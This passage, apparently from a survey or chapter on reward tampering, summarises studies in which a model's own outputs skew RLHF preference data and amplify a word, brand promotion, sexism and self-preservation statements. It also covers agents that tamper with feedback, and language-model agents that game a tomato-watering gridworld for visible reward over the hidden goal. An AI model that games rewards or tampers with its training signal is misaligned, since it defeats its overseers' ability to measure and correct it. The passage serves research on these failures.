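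One easily overlooked path runs through RLHF, where the answers that annotators compare often come from the model in training. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied this path in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a small language model to respond to certain prompts with either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor ones that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

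When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79.4 percent of the time. But in 41 percent of the resulting training pairs, only the winner contained the word, while only the loser did in about one pair in a thousand. The reward model fitted to these pairs preferred the answer with the word 76.9 percent of the time when the two answers were otherwise similar. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing it from 19 to 100 percent. The same method amplified brand promotion, sexism and expressions of self-preservation when the policy chose the best of several answers.

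The path through the preference data explains only part of this. When Hahm and colleagues used outside reward models without this bias to select answers, the word still became more common, because the policy's good answers contained it. They built the link between the word and quality on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that models develop such links by themselves.

RLHF illustrates the difference between an incentive and an effect. Within each round, the policy maximises a frozen reward model and ignores the next one, much like the agent on the grid that ignores later changes. The policy's answers therefore affect its future reward even though it has no incentive to shape that reward.

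### Bad rewards and agents that don't fit the diagram

Everitt and colleagues say that their designs do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward. If the test score is the reward, a tutor that optimises the current reward function will drill as much as before, since drilling doesn't change that function. The designs don't prevent reward misidentification either, for the same reason. The robot that moved the spoon behind the patient's head had not altered its learned reward, which was wrong for that position.

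A more basic objection is that a trained network may not maximise the utility in the diagram. Uesato and colleagues argue that one can't infer an algorithm's objective from its feedback. Their own Q-learning method corrects for the fact that the agent requests feedback on some actions more often than others. Removing this correction leaves the feedback function unchanged, but the method can then converge on tampering. In the apple room, the tampering rate rose from 12 to 19 percent without it. They therefore prove results about the learning process directly, without assuming a utility. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that although MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning supplies, a model might still pursue a multi-step cheat because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

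Language models make this objection more pressing because they start with tendencies that no reward in the diagram produced. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on older safety gridworlds. The prompts gave the grid and the available actions but not the goal. In one world, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also reach a square that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points of visible reward and only 3.4 on the hidden measure of tomatoes actually watered, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both. The diagram was the same for both models, but only GPT-5-mini's reward diverged from the goal.

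Further training with reinforcement learning on smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden reward and sometimes lowered it. Çağatan and Zhao say this happened because the models were competent enough to find a rewarding habit early and then stopped exploring.

Good behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. In a world that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the best possible hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect. It walked straight into the square and, when it couldn't move, concluded that it must have picked the object up.
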